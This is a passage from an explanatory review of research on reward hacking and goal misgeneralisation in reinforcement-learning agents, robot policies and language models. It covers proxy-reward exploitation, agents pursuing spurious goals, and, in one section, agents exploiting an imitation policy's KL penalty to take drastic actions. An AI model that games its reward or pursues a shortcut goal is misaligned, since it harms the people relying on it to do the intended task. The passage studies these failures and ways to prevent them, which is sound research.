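3. The distance is d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖.

This distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove that it bounds worst-case regret from above and below. This regret is the most true return an agent could lose by moving to a policy that the other reward ranks at least as high, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. In a given environment, it is at most one constant times the distance and at least another constant times the distance. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that a large loss is possible. EPIC has no such lower bound, because it can be above 0 for rewards that always rank policies identically.

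In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. However, a STARC distance takes account of the environment's dynamics, so it may no longer be accurate if they change. If someone changed the floor in the example so that the robot always moved one cell, the two rewards would no longer be equivalent, but a STARC distance calculated on the old floor would not reflect this. EPIC is therefore safer when the dynamics may change in unknown ways.

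STARC's theorems cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and estimates in larger ones can be far off. In the Reacher task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, though the correct value was 0. On the same scale, which omits the factor of ½, the estimate for the reward's exact opposite was about 1.7, so the shaped copy was still correctly ranked as closer. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the practical version needs an estimate of each state's value, which can take nearly as much computation as the policy training these distances were meant to avoid.

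Outside benchmarks, there is usually no true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. But models trained on the same data may agree because they all learned the same spurious feature.

### Working out the goal of a trained agent

A designer might try to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour instead of testing one suspected feature at a time. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it requires an assumption about how goals lead to actions, for example that the agent nearly always chooses the best action. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong assumption can lead the designer to infer a very wrong reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can identify a goal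 in principle if the agent optimises and generalises perfectly and acts in environments the observer can design and fully observe. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language models.

*IR³* (2026) uses the *change* in a language model's behaviour during training. It assumes that an answer's probability after training is proportional to its old probability times e^r, where r is the answer's reward. (Luo and colleagues used a formula of the same kind to explain their drawer results.) Turned round, the assumption gives

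r = log(new probability / old probability) + a constant

Suppose training raises the probability of a flattering answer from 2% to 16% and that of a correct answer from 20% to 40%. The natural logarithms of these ratios (8 and 2) are about 2.1 and 0.7, so the training favoured flattery more, even though correct answers are still more common. In practice, the method trains a separate reward network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains several answers by the original model.

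*IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can explain the same policy. A reconstructed reward also cannot show by itself whether the training reward was wrong. Such a method might recover a reward for moving right from the CoinRun agent, although the training reward was for reaching the coin. The designer would still have to compare the two.

Other researchers look for goals inside the network. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that estimates a piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) applied probes to a network that had learned to predict the behaviour of agents in a grid world, to see whether they could identify the current subgoal. Their accuracy rose from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The network had never received labels for the subgoals,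 so this is evidence that it had learned something about them. But the probes were still wrong about half the time, and the subgoals belonged to the agents whose behaviour the network was predicting. Even a successful probe shows only that information is present, not that it controls what the network does. Mini and colleagues had stronger evidence for their maze mouse, because they could redirect the mouse by changing the network's activity.

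Even someone who fully knows an agent's goal might not be able to predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible when conditions change, given an observer who is unsure how the agent believes its environment works. An agent with the right goal but a false belief could walk to the wrong corner, just as an agent with the wrong goal could.

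A designer can avoid some of this guesswork by training a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that trains a policy as a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that ends in an action. In a small grid world with lava, people could see from the tree alone that the agent had learned the wrong goal, without specially designed test levels. A corrected policy then solved levels with random goal positions and varied lava, and its tree was still readable. The tree is the policy itself, so there is no risk that a simplified explanation leaves out what matters. It is much less clear that a readable tree could control a robot from camera images.

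## Can training situations be chosen to rule out shortcuts?

A designer who finds that an agent has learned the wrong goal can change the situations it trains in. More variety helps only if it separates the goal from the shortcut. CoinRun's training levels varied in layout but not in the coin's position. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

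The same problem occurs on a much larger scale in robot data. Open X-Embodiment contains over a million recorded robot attempts, combined from many smaller collections. Each was recorded in its own setting, so the look of a scene indicates which tasks are likely. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked three models trained on this data to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The researchers reproduced the fault in a robot that had learned one instruction from camera position A and another from position B. When they gave the second instruction from position A, the robot carried out the first.

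Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, goes with a relevant one, such as the instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two collections that share no viewpoints or instructions, the measure is

I = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety (entropy, in bits) of both factors within the two collections. With one viewpoint and one instruction in each, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four of each, equally common, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. This looks like a large improvement, but the viewpoint still identifies the collection with certainty, so a model can still rule out half of the eight instructions from the camera position alone. Filming every instruction equally often from every viewpoint would remove the link.

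### When distinguishing levels are rare

The standard way to vary training is *domain randomisation*, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix and trains the agent to maximise its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can leave a wrong goal in place, and that a different training objective rules it out under certain conditions.

Their theory compares the true goal with one wrong goal. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the wrong goal falls more than C short of the best true return. The definition requires only one such policy because an agent pursuing the wrong goal can still achieve the true one by luck. For example, a coin in the middle of an open grid lies on only some of the shortest routes to the corner.

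Suppose a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and a larger share β of the levels in use. The dangerous case is α close to 0 and β close to 1. Suppose also that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, some policy π that pursues the wrong goal everywhere satisfies both of these conditions:

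V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

V_use(π) < max V_use − βC

Here V is the average true return. To prove this, we choose behaviour for π in each distinguishing level that is best for the wrong goal and loses more than C. In the other levels, pursuing the wrong goal loses no true return. The loss in any level is at most 1, so π loses at most α on average in training, which is within the margin. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, π loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.45 in use.

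Raising α just above ε may not be enough. If pursuing the wrong goal lowers the return by 0.3 in each distinguishing level, a 5% share of these levels lowers the training return by only 0.015, which is within the margin of 0.02. The share would have to exceed 0.02/0.3, or about 6.7%.

### Training for the worst case

The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst level instead of its average. A policy's regret in a level θ is

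G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is over all policies π′. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The second theorem states that if

max G(π; θ) ≤ min max G(π′; θ) + ε

with the inner maximum over all available levels and the minimum over all policies, then for any mix of those levels

V_use(π) ≥ max V_use − ε

The proof requires that the agent can see which level it is in. One policy can then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels. With ε = 0.02, the shortfall in deployment is at most 0.02, however rare the distinguishing levels were originally. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best under every possible mix is within ε of minimax regret.

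The same ε is much harder to reach here. An agent with an average shortfall of 0.02 may have a shortfall of 1 in a few levels, and minimax regret training has to find all of those levels and fix the agent's behaviour in them. If the search only finds levels where the shortfall is within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

Hidden information further weakens the minimax regret guarantee. Suppose a parcel lies behind one of two doors, and nothing tells the agent which. Choosing by coin toss has a regret of 0.5, and no policy has a smaller worst-case regret. In a separate level where the agent can see the parcel, minimax regret gives it no reason to reduce its regret below 0.5, because the worst case would stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this gap to the guarantee, and note that a refined version of minimax regret can address it.

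Training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest is a simpler rule, but it fails because the lowest returns come from levels that nobody could solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in mazes with cheese as the goal, levels with the cheese walled off filled about 80% of the training store for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of ordinary random levels. The agents did badly even in familiar levels. An unsolvable level has a regret of 0, so a search for high regret does not select it.

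### How a program searches for high regret

In practice, a program called the *adversary* selects the agent's training levels. In prioritised level replay, the adversary keeps a store of levels (4,096 in these experiments). Sometimes it draws new levels from the ordinary random mix, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest regret. At other times it trains the agent on stored levels and updates their regret estimates.

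For example, suppose 1% of new levels are distinguishing and the agent has mastered all the others. A random batch of 256 levels contains two or three distinguishing ones. If the adversary examines 10,000 levels and picks the 256 with the highest regret, the batch contains about 100 distinguishing ones. Once the agent learns the true goal, the regret in those levels falls and the adversary selects other levels.

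A more advanced method, ACCEL, also edits stored levels, for instance by adding a wall or moving the starting point, and keeps the edited versions with high regret. It can therefore make many variants of a useful level that appeared only once in the random mix.

Both methods need the best achievable return in a level, which is normally unknown. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that calculating it exactly is impractical in complex environments because this requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested two versions. One uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other solves each maze with a route-finding algorithm, which shows how well the method could work with perfect estimates.

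### Results in three mazes

The agent was a mouse in a 13-by-13 maze. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese usually lay in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it usually lay on a dish. The dish appeared in six channels of the agent's input and the cheese in one. In Keys and Chests, the usual levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

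| Maze | Domain randomisation | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Learned the wrong goal until the share was about 10% | Every version worked at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Worked from about 1% | Worked at some shares where domain randomisation failed |
| Keys and Chests | Learned the wrong goal until the share was about 10% | ACCEL worked with exact regret but did worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

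The agents failed because of goal misgeneralisation rather than a loss of skill, since they still did well in the usual levels and reached the corner or the dish in the others. The thresholds also show that the 2% figure from CoinRun does not apply generally.

With exact regret, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. At a share of 0.001%, its published settings imply that the random mix supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels out of 1.6 million in each of the cheese mazes, so copying and editing those few was apparently enough to avoid the wrong goal.

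Longer training helped domain randomisation a little, as the first theorem would suggest if more training reduces ε. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. At lower shares, domain randomisation still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The dish's prominence also mattered. Domain randomisation was fairly robust even at small shares when the dish appeared in one channel, as the cheese did, but it was much more vulnerable when the dish appeared in more channels. The adversary picked out distinguishing levels at about the same rate regardless of the number of channels.

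### Levels the adversary missed

Prioritised level replay can only repeat levels that the random mix has produced, so it failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy a distinguishing level but could not create one from an ordinary level. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL succeeded even if the random mix contained no distinguishing levels. The designer had to let the cheese's position vary, but didn't need to know that the corner was a spurious feature.

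In Keys and Chests, a different weakness appeared, which is that estimated regret can be too low when the agent has never achieved a high return in a level. As an invented example, suppose the agent can open three chests in a distinguishing level but always wastes so much time on keys that it opens only one. Its best return so far is about 1, so the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. In an ordinary level where it opens one chest on some attempts and three on others, averaging two, the estimate is 1. The adversary would therefore choose the ordinary level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this kind of bias is the likely reason for ACCEL's poor result, since the agents rarely reached a high return in distinguishing levels by chance.

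Learnability, a popular substitute for regret, may have the same weakness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it to favour levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The usual score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A level where the agent always runs past the coin has p = 0 and so scores 0, just like a level the agent has mastered. Learnability had not been tested against goal misgeneralisation when Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote, so it is unclear whether agents succeed by accident often enough to avoid this problem. Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, as in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026).

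The team tested trained mouse agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The theorem covers only levels that the designer can train on. A simulator can often provide the levels needed, but a robot that learns in one real kitchen is limited to that kitchen's layout. If every available level is non-distinguishing, no choice among them will reveal the wrong goal.

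The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels. These levels are unusual by definition, and a hand-written or learned reward is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations. An adversary that measures regret with a faulty reward could make the problem worse. Suppose a reward model gives a higher score for opening the wrong drawer in some rare arrangement of a kitchen. A robot that opens the right drawer would then appear to have high regret, so the adversary would repeatedly select that arrangement, and training would teach the robot to open the wrong drawer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may fail in such cases and suggest treating the goal as uncertain there. The next section discusses this approach through inverse reward design.

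### Asking an expert

If the designer can't produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the shortcut before the agent is used, the agent could ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another, the expert, with randomly placed coins. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

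The first tests used five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next action. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of its training steps. All five did better than no help. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin.

The researchers then used an anomaly detector, a program that learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags unusual ones. It did slightly better than the first five measures when applied to the screen image, and clearly better when applied to the agent's internal activity.

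An agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the better anomaly detector and significantly better than the measures of uncertainty. Every request hands control to an agent that knows where to go, so almost any pattern of asking should beat no help. Random asking is therefore a fairer baseline than no help, and none of the methods clearly beat it. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because many came early in the level.

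To see how much better the timing could be, they trained two programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask:

| Information the program received | Asked when a coin was present | Asked when no coin was present |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal activity | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both programs did better than the expert playing alone. The program that received the agent's internal activity asked for help near ledges, where coins often lay, and did not respond to the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, because Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin had a small influence on their agent. Still, an agent that barely represents the coin has little basis for detecting that it is out of place.

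A larger test also found no reliable method. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert and when it should take it back, across 19 environments and more than 2,600 trained policies. The agent received a penalty for each step of help, and the size of the penalty varied. At the largest penalty, leaving everything to the expert earned roughly zero reward. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. The benchmark covers unfamiliar tasks in general, so an agent can fail on it without having learned a wrong goal.

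### Telling the agent its goal

A reward of 10 at the end of a level fits both "reach the coin" and "reach the wall", but an instruction to get the coin specifies which goal is meant. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe language instructions as a complementary remedy that could steer an agent's inductive bias towards the right goal. However, if a scene always comes with the same task in training, the agent can learn what to do from the scene alone, without needing the instruction.

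Robot models that receive camera images and a written instruction show how often this happens. Most of them learn by copying demonstrations rather than from a reward, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model trained with them.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three trained models on new instructions in familiar scenes. The best, π0.5, carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of attempts and the old task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. Some of the new tasks involved unfamiliar objects, so lack of skill may explain part of the low success, but a robot that skilfully completes the old task is pursuing the wrong goal. Removing the old task's object from one set of scenes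 raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%.

Their remedy compares the action a model chooses with the instruction to the one chosen without it, and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than usual. When a separately trained model provided the action without the instruction, this raised π0.5's success on new instructions to 21.7% but lowered its completion of the old tasks to 36.2%.

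Making a model respond more strongly to instructions doesn't help if the instruction triggers a shortcut. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. Five of six models almost always closed the gripper where the requested object used to be. The sixth, π0.5, reached the object in its new position in only 42 of 200 attempts. When the researchers instead requested a different object in the same scene, three models still went to the original task's location. The other three (π0.5 in most attempts) went to where the newly named object had been in training, because they had learned to use its name as a cue for a location.

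In π0.5, the part of the network that processes the object's name did attend to the moved object. Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which the instruction influences movement. One passes through the image and helps locate the object, and the other goes directly to the action. By a stricter count, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the model still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, because the object was in its usual place and both routes pointed there.

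They then strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct one, without retraining the model. This raised the success rate on a set of tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%. Most attempts still failed, so the correction recovers only part of the performance lost to the shortcut.

Ruling out these two shortcuts requires different training situations. Giving several instructions in the same scene makes it harder to infer the task from the scene alone. In one set of Fang and colleagues' tests, every task shared a single scene, and models that received no instruction succeeded at most about 10% of the time. But varying the instructions doesn't separate an object's name from its usual place. That requires moving the object while keeping the instruction the same.

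## Can an agent be made to distrust its reward in unfamiliar situations?

Training cannot cover every situation an agent will meet, so an agent could also treat its reward as possibly wrong. It would then act cautiously, or ask for guidance, in situations the designer probably never considered.

### A designer who never saw lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot has to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so the designer's reward covers only dirt, grass and the target. About 5% of the test map is lava, and a robot that follows the written reward literally may walk through it.

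Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes only that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour *in the training environment*. The method describes each route by its features, such as the number of steps on each terrain, and each reward by the weights it gives those features. It then works as follows:

1. The robot plans a route on the training map using the written reward. Call the features of this route φ.
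2. For each candidate true reward w, it calculates how good that route would be, w·φ, and compares this with the routes that other written rewards would have produced.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to turn these comparisons into a probability for each candidate.
4. On a new map, it draws a sample of plausible candidates and picks the route that does best under the worst of them.

The probability in step 3 is

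P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · e^(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β measures how reliably designers write good rewards. Z(w) adds up e^(β w·φᵢ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φᵢ describes the route that reward i produces.

For an invented example, let β be 1 and let every step cost 1. The designer could write "avoid grass", which produces an eight-step route on dirt, or "ignore grass", which produces a six-step route with four steps on grass. She writes "avoid grass". Consider two candidates for the true reward:

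| Candidate true reward | Return on the dirt route | Return on the grass route | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each grass step costs 2 extra | −8 | −14 | 0.998 |
| Grass costs nothing extra | −8 | −6 | 0.119 |

If both candidates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that grass is costly is now 0.998 / (0.998 + 0.119), or about 89%.

Suppose two candidates agree about grass, but one gives lava no extra penalty and the other gives it a penalty of 100. Neither training route crosses lava, so each route has the same return under both candidates. The chance that she writes "avoid grass" is therefore 0.998 under either candidate, and the candidates' probabilities stay at 50% each. The robot has learned about grass from the written reward, but nothing about lava.

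On the new map, a four-step route crosses one lava cell and an eight-step detour avoids it. The short route returns −4 or −104, depending on the candidate, and the detour returns −8 under both. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, but one that maximised its *average* return would cross the lava if it gave the candidate that penalises lava a probability below 4%.

Worst-case planning depends on where a reward's zero point lies. Suppose the robot scores every route by how much better it is than the detour. The detour then scores 0 under every candidate reward, so the robot will choose another route only if it is better under all of them. A different comparison route could lead to a different choice. In a preliminary test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing with the average features of the training behaviour.

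### Results with and without a lava detector

In the simplest tests, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava. Inverse reward design kept it off the lava much more reliably than taking the reward literally did. In another version, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava. One sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target, and the other's resembled those for grass. The robot that took its reward literally could mistake lava for the target, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

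A robot in a real environment is unlikely to have an indicator for something its designer forgot. In a harder test, the robot therefore observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The results were much like those with indicators, although neither the reward nor the inputs included an explicit label for lava.

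Inverse reward design did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then rewarded the labels. The method had to explain behaviour based on these labels with a linear reward on the raw numbers, which is a harder problem. The literal robot also did worse, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target.

### What caution costs

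Calculating Z(w) requires planning a route for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled a few of these rewards, or treated the training route as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. Planning is still the bottleneck, and their maps were small.

The candidates must also include something close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no linear reward would capture what the designer wants, and the robot would have only wrong candidates to choose from.

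A cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as dangerous ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would stay away from a giant pot of gold. It would also doubt a correct reward. In CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" produce the same training behaviour, so the agent would treat both as plausible even if the designer had correctly written "reach the coin".

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) tests a simpler form of caution, which lowers an action's score when several value estimates, or several simulated annotators, disagree about it. In a 10-by-10 grid with traps that paid reward, this cut trap visits from about 4,290 to 274, but average reward also fell from 165.87 to 1.23. Much of that fall is intended, since the agent was meant to avoid the traps, but reaching the goal was worth 10, so the agent may seldom have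 reached it. The method also assumes that estimates disagree where the reward is wrong, but estimates that rely on the same spurious feature may agree.

### Asking instead of avoiding

The designer could resolve some of the robot's doubts. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a flight-booking agent. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her reward penalises price and stopovers, and the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she leaves the reward as it is. She never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the best flight in training was a daytime one.

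Ordinary inverse reward design learns from this only that the $7 flight is best. The active version offers Alice two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would lead the agent to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She dislikes both but chooses the second, which shows that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

Questions about second-best options can reveal much more about the true reward than a single written reward does. If there are five possible rewards, asking which is best has five possible answers, while comparing them in pairs can reveal which of 120 possible orders they fall in. The program picks the question whose answer should give it the most information about the true reward.

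In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small random questions led to better behaviour in new environments than the ordinary method. Well-chosen questions did better still. However, the program learns only from what each reward would make the agent do in the training environment. Its questions can cover overnight flights if that environment contains them, but it can't learn what the designer thinks of lava from a map without any.

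### A penalty for unfamiliar visits

Laidlaw and colleagues avoid listing candidate rewards by keeping the agent near a reference policy, under which the proxy reward is known to correlate with the true one. Their agent maximises

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

As before, J̃ is the proxy return, σ̃ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, r is the correlation, and χ² measures how much the agent's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

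Developers of language models usually penalise differences in action probabilities instead, which are easier to calculate. But over a long task, small differences in action can add up to very different outcomes. Suppose a reference policy steps left or right with equal probability, and a new policy steps right 55% of the time. Their action probabilities differ by only 5 percentage points at each step, but after 1,000 steps the new policy is on average 100 cells to the right, about three times as far as the reference policy typically strays. In the glucose task, an agent that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step left the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no form of penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

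Using χ² instead of the more common KL divergence also matters. If an agent visits a place 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds about 1,000 to χ² but only about 7 to the KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio.

Nobody can calculate the visits exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the agent's steps from the reference policy's. The agent then earns less reward for steps that look unlike the reference policy's.

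The table gives median true reward over five runs. Both penalties use χ², so they differ only in what they compare:

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
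| Tomato Watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visits prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. In the traffic and glucose tasks, it also closed about 85% of the performance gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the epidemic task it closed only 11%, perhaps because much better policies there behave very differently from the reference policy.

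These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because each penalty is shown at the strength that gave the best *true* reward, which a designer normally can't measure. The formula for λ doesn't fully solve this, since estimating r also takes some knowledge of the true reward. However, the penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalty on action probabilities did.

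### When the reference is an imitation

The reference policy is often a network trained to imitate people, and it may be a poor guide in new situations. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows how this weakens a KL penalty. Suppose the network's training data don't show how people behave in a power cut. With no evidence to rule out some drastic action, the network gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes that action then has a KL divergence from the network of only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, even though its divergence from people is infinite if they would never take the action.

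Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and favours simple ones. After any event that has never happened before, an agent can switch to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. This policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at most roughly the length of a short program that describes the event and the reward. More training data makes simple new events scarcer, though extremely slowly, and doesn't lower the limit for a given new event.

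Real networks are not ideal imitators, but a language model that Cohen and colleagues trained under such a penalty exploited the imitator's uncertainty in a similar way. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose instead an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, rather than spreading probability across the possibilities. This imitator has good theoretical guarantees, but nobody can compute it exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no approximation to test.

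### Repairing the reward

A designer could also correct the reward itself. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, published in October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the written reward and learn a correction g for each transition:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

They train an agent on the current reward, ask which attempt is better in each pair drawn from the agent and a reference policy, update g, and repeat.

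The answers alone don't determine the correction. Suppose the proxy gives 10 to an attempt in which a car blocks the on-ramp and 8 to one in which it merges, and a person prefers the merge. The program could add more than 2 to the merge or subtract more than 2 from the blocking. Adding to the merge would also raise the reward for whatever mediocre driving that attempt contained. The training objective therefore has three parts:

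- The repaired reward should agree with people's choices.
- If the original proxy already ranked a pair correctly, g should stay near 0 on both attempts.
- If the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, g should stay near 0 on the *preferred* attempt, so that the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one.

The last two parts fade out over time, in case the proxy's errors are not mainly ones of excessive generosity.

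Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on the same four tasks, with three runs of each. After two corrections, it scored well above every alternative in three tasks, and in traffic it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it at least matched the best alternative in every task. It also beat the occupancy penalty, which did not work well here because it kept the agent close to poor reference policies. The repair method uses the reference policy only for contrast, and it still matched or beat the alternatives when that policy was randomly initialised.

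A program supplied the judgements in these tests, and people might find them much harder to make than the program did. One attempt in the glucose task has 5,760 five-minute steps, or 20 days of treatment. The method also corrects only what appears in the attempts. It could stop a robot from exploiting lava it had met in training, but its correction for lava would be guesswork if neither policy had ever met any.

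### Training against the worst plausible reward

Instead of trusting one proxy, an agent can train for the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the set of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. Let z be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. The worst possible change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then

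r·z − √((1 − r²)(χ² − z²))

This is tighter than the bound behind the occupancy penalty. In the earlier example with three situations, it guarantees a gain of 0.69 standard deviations, rather than 0.47, for an agent that always chooses the ordinary situation B. For an agent that always chooses the rare situation C, where the proxy is badly wrong, it gives a fall of 17.5, which matches the actual fall.

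The formula applies only to places that the reference policy sometimes visits. Elsewhere the correlation puts no limit on the reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad and the agent should avoid those places. In five environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the occupancy penalty. A variant for rewards built from known features also shows which features the worst reward would weight most heavily, so a designer can see what the policy is being trained to withstand.

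The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true reward. Setting r too high may exclude it, while setting r too low makes the agent overcautious. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends worst-case training to goals that a sum of rewards can't express, such as exploring widely, but it too assumes that the designer knows how far the training goal might be from the true one.

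### Ignoring differences that don't affect behaviour

The search for the worst reward can waste effort on rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and so rank all policies identically. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, November 2026) proposes replacing each group of such rewards with one representative.

Their smallest example has two actions that lead to the same place, with rewards r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 1. Adding the same amount to both doesn't change which action is better, so only r₁ − r₂ matters. The plausible reward pairs fill a square, but a single line across it covers every difference that affects behaviour. In theory, a search for the worst reward wouldn't move in the irrelevant direction, but in practice noise in the estimates makes it drift that way. In a small grid world, a substantial share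 of each ordinary search step went in irrelevant directions, and removing that share led to a higher worst-case return.

The representative must be chosen carefully, for the same reason the zero point mattered in Lavaland. In the square, the worst reward for every policy is r₁ = r₂ = 0, so all policies tie. If the representative sets r₂ to 0 and r₁ to the difference, the best policy in the worst case is always to take action 2. If it centres the two rewards around 0, the best policy is to toss a coin. The paper's proof that the worst-case value stays the same requires shaping to add nothing to any policy's return, and the researchers add a term to the training objective to enforce this.

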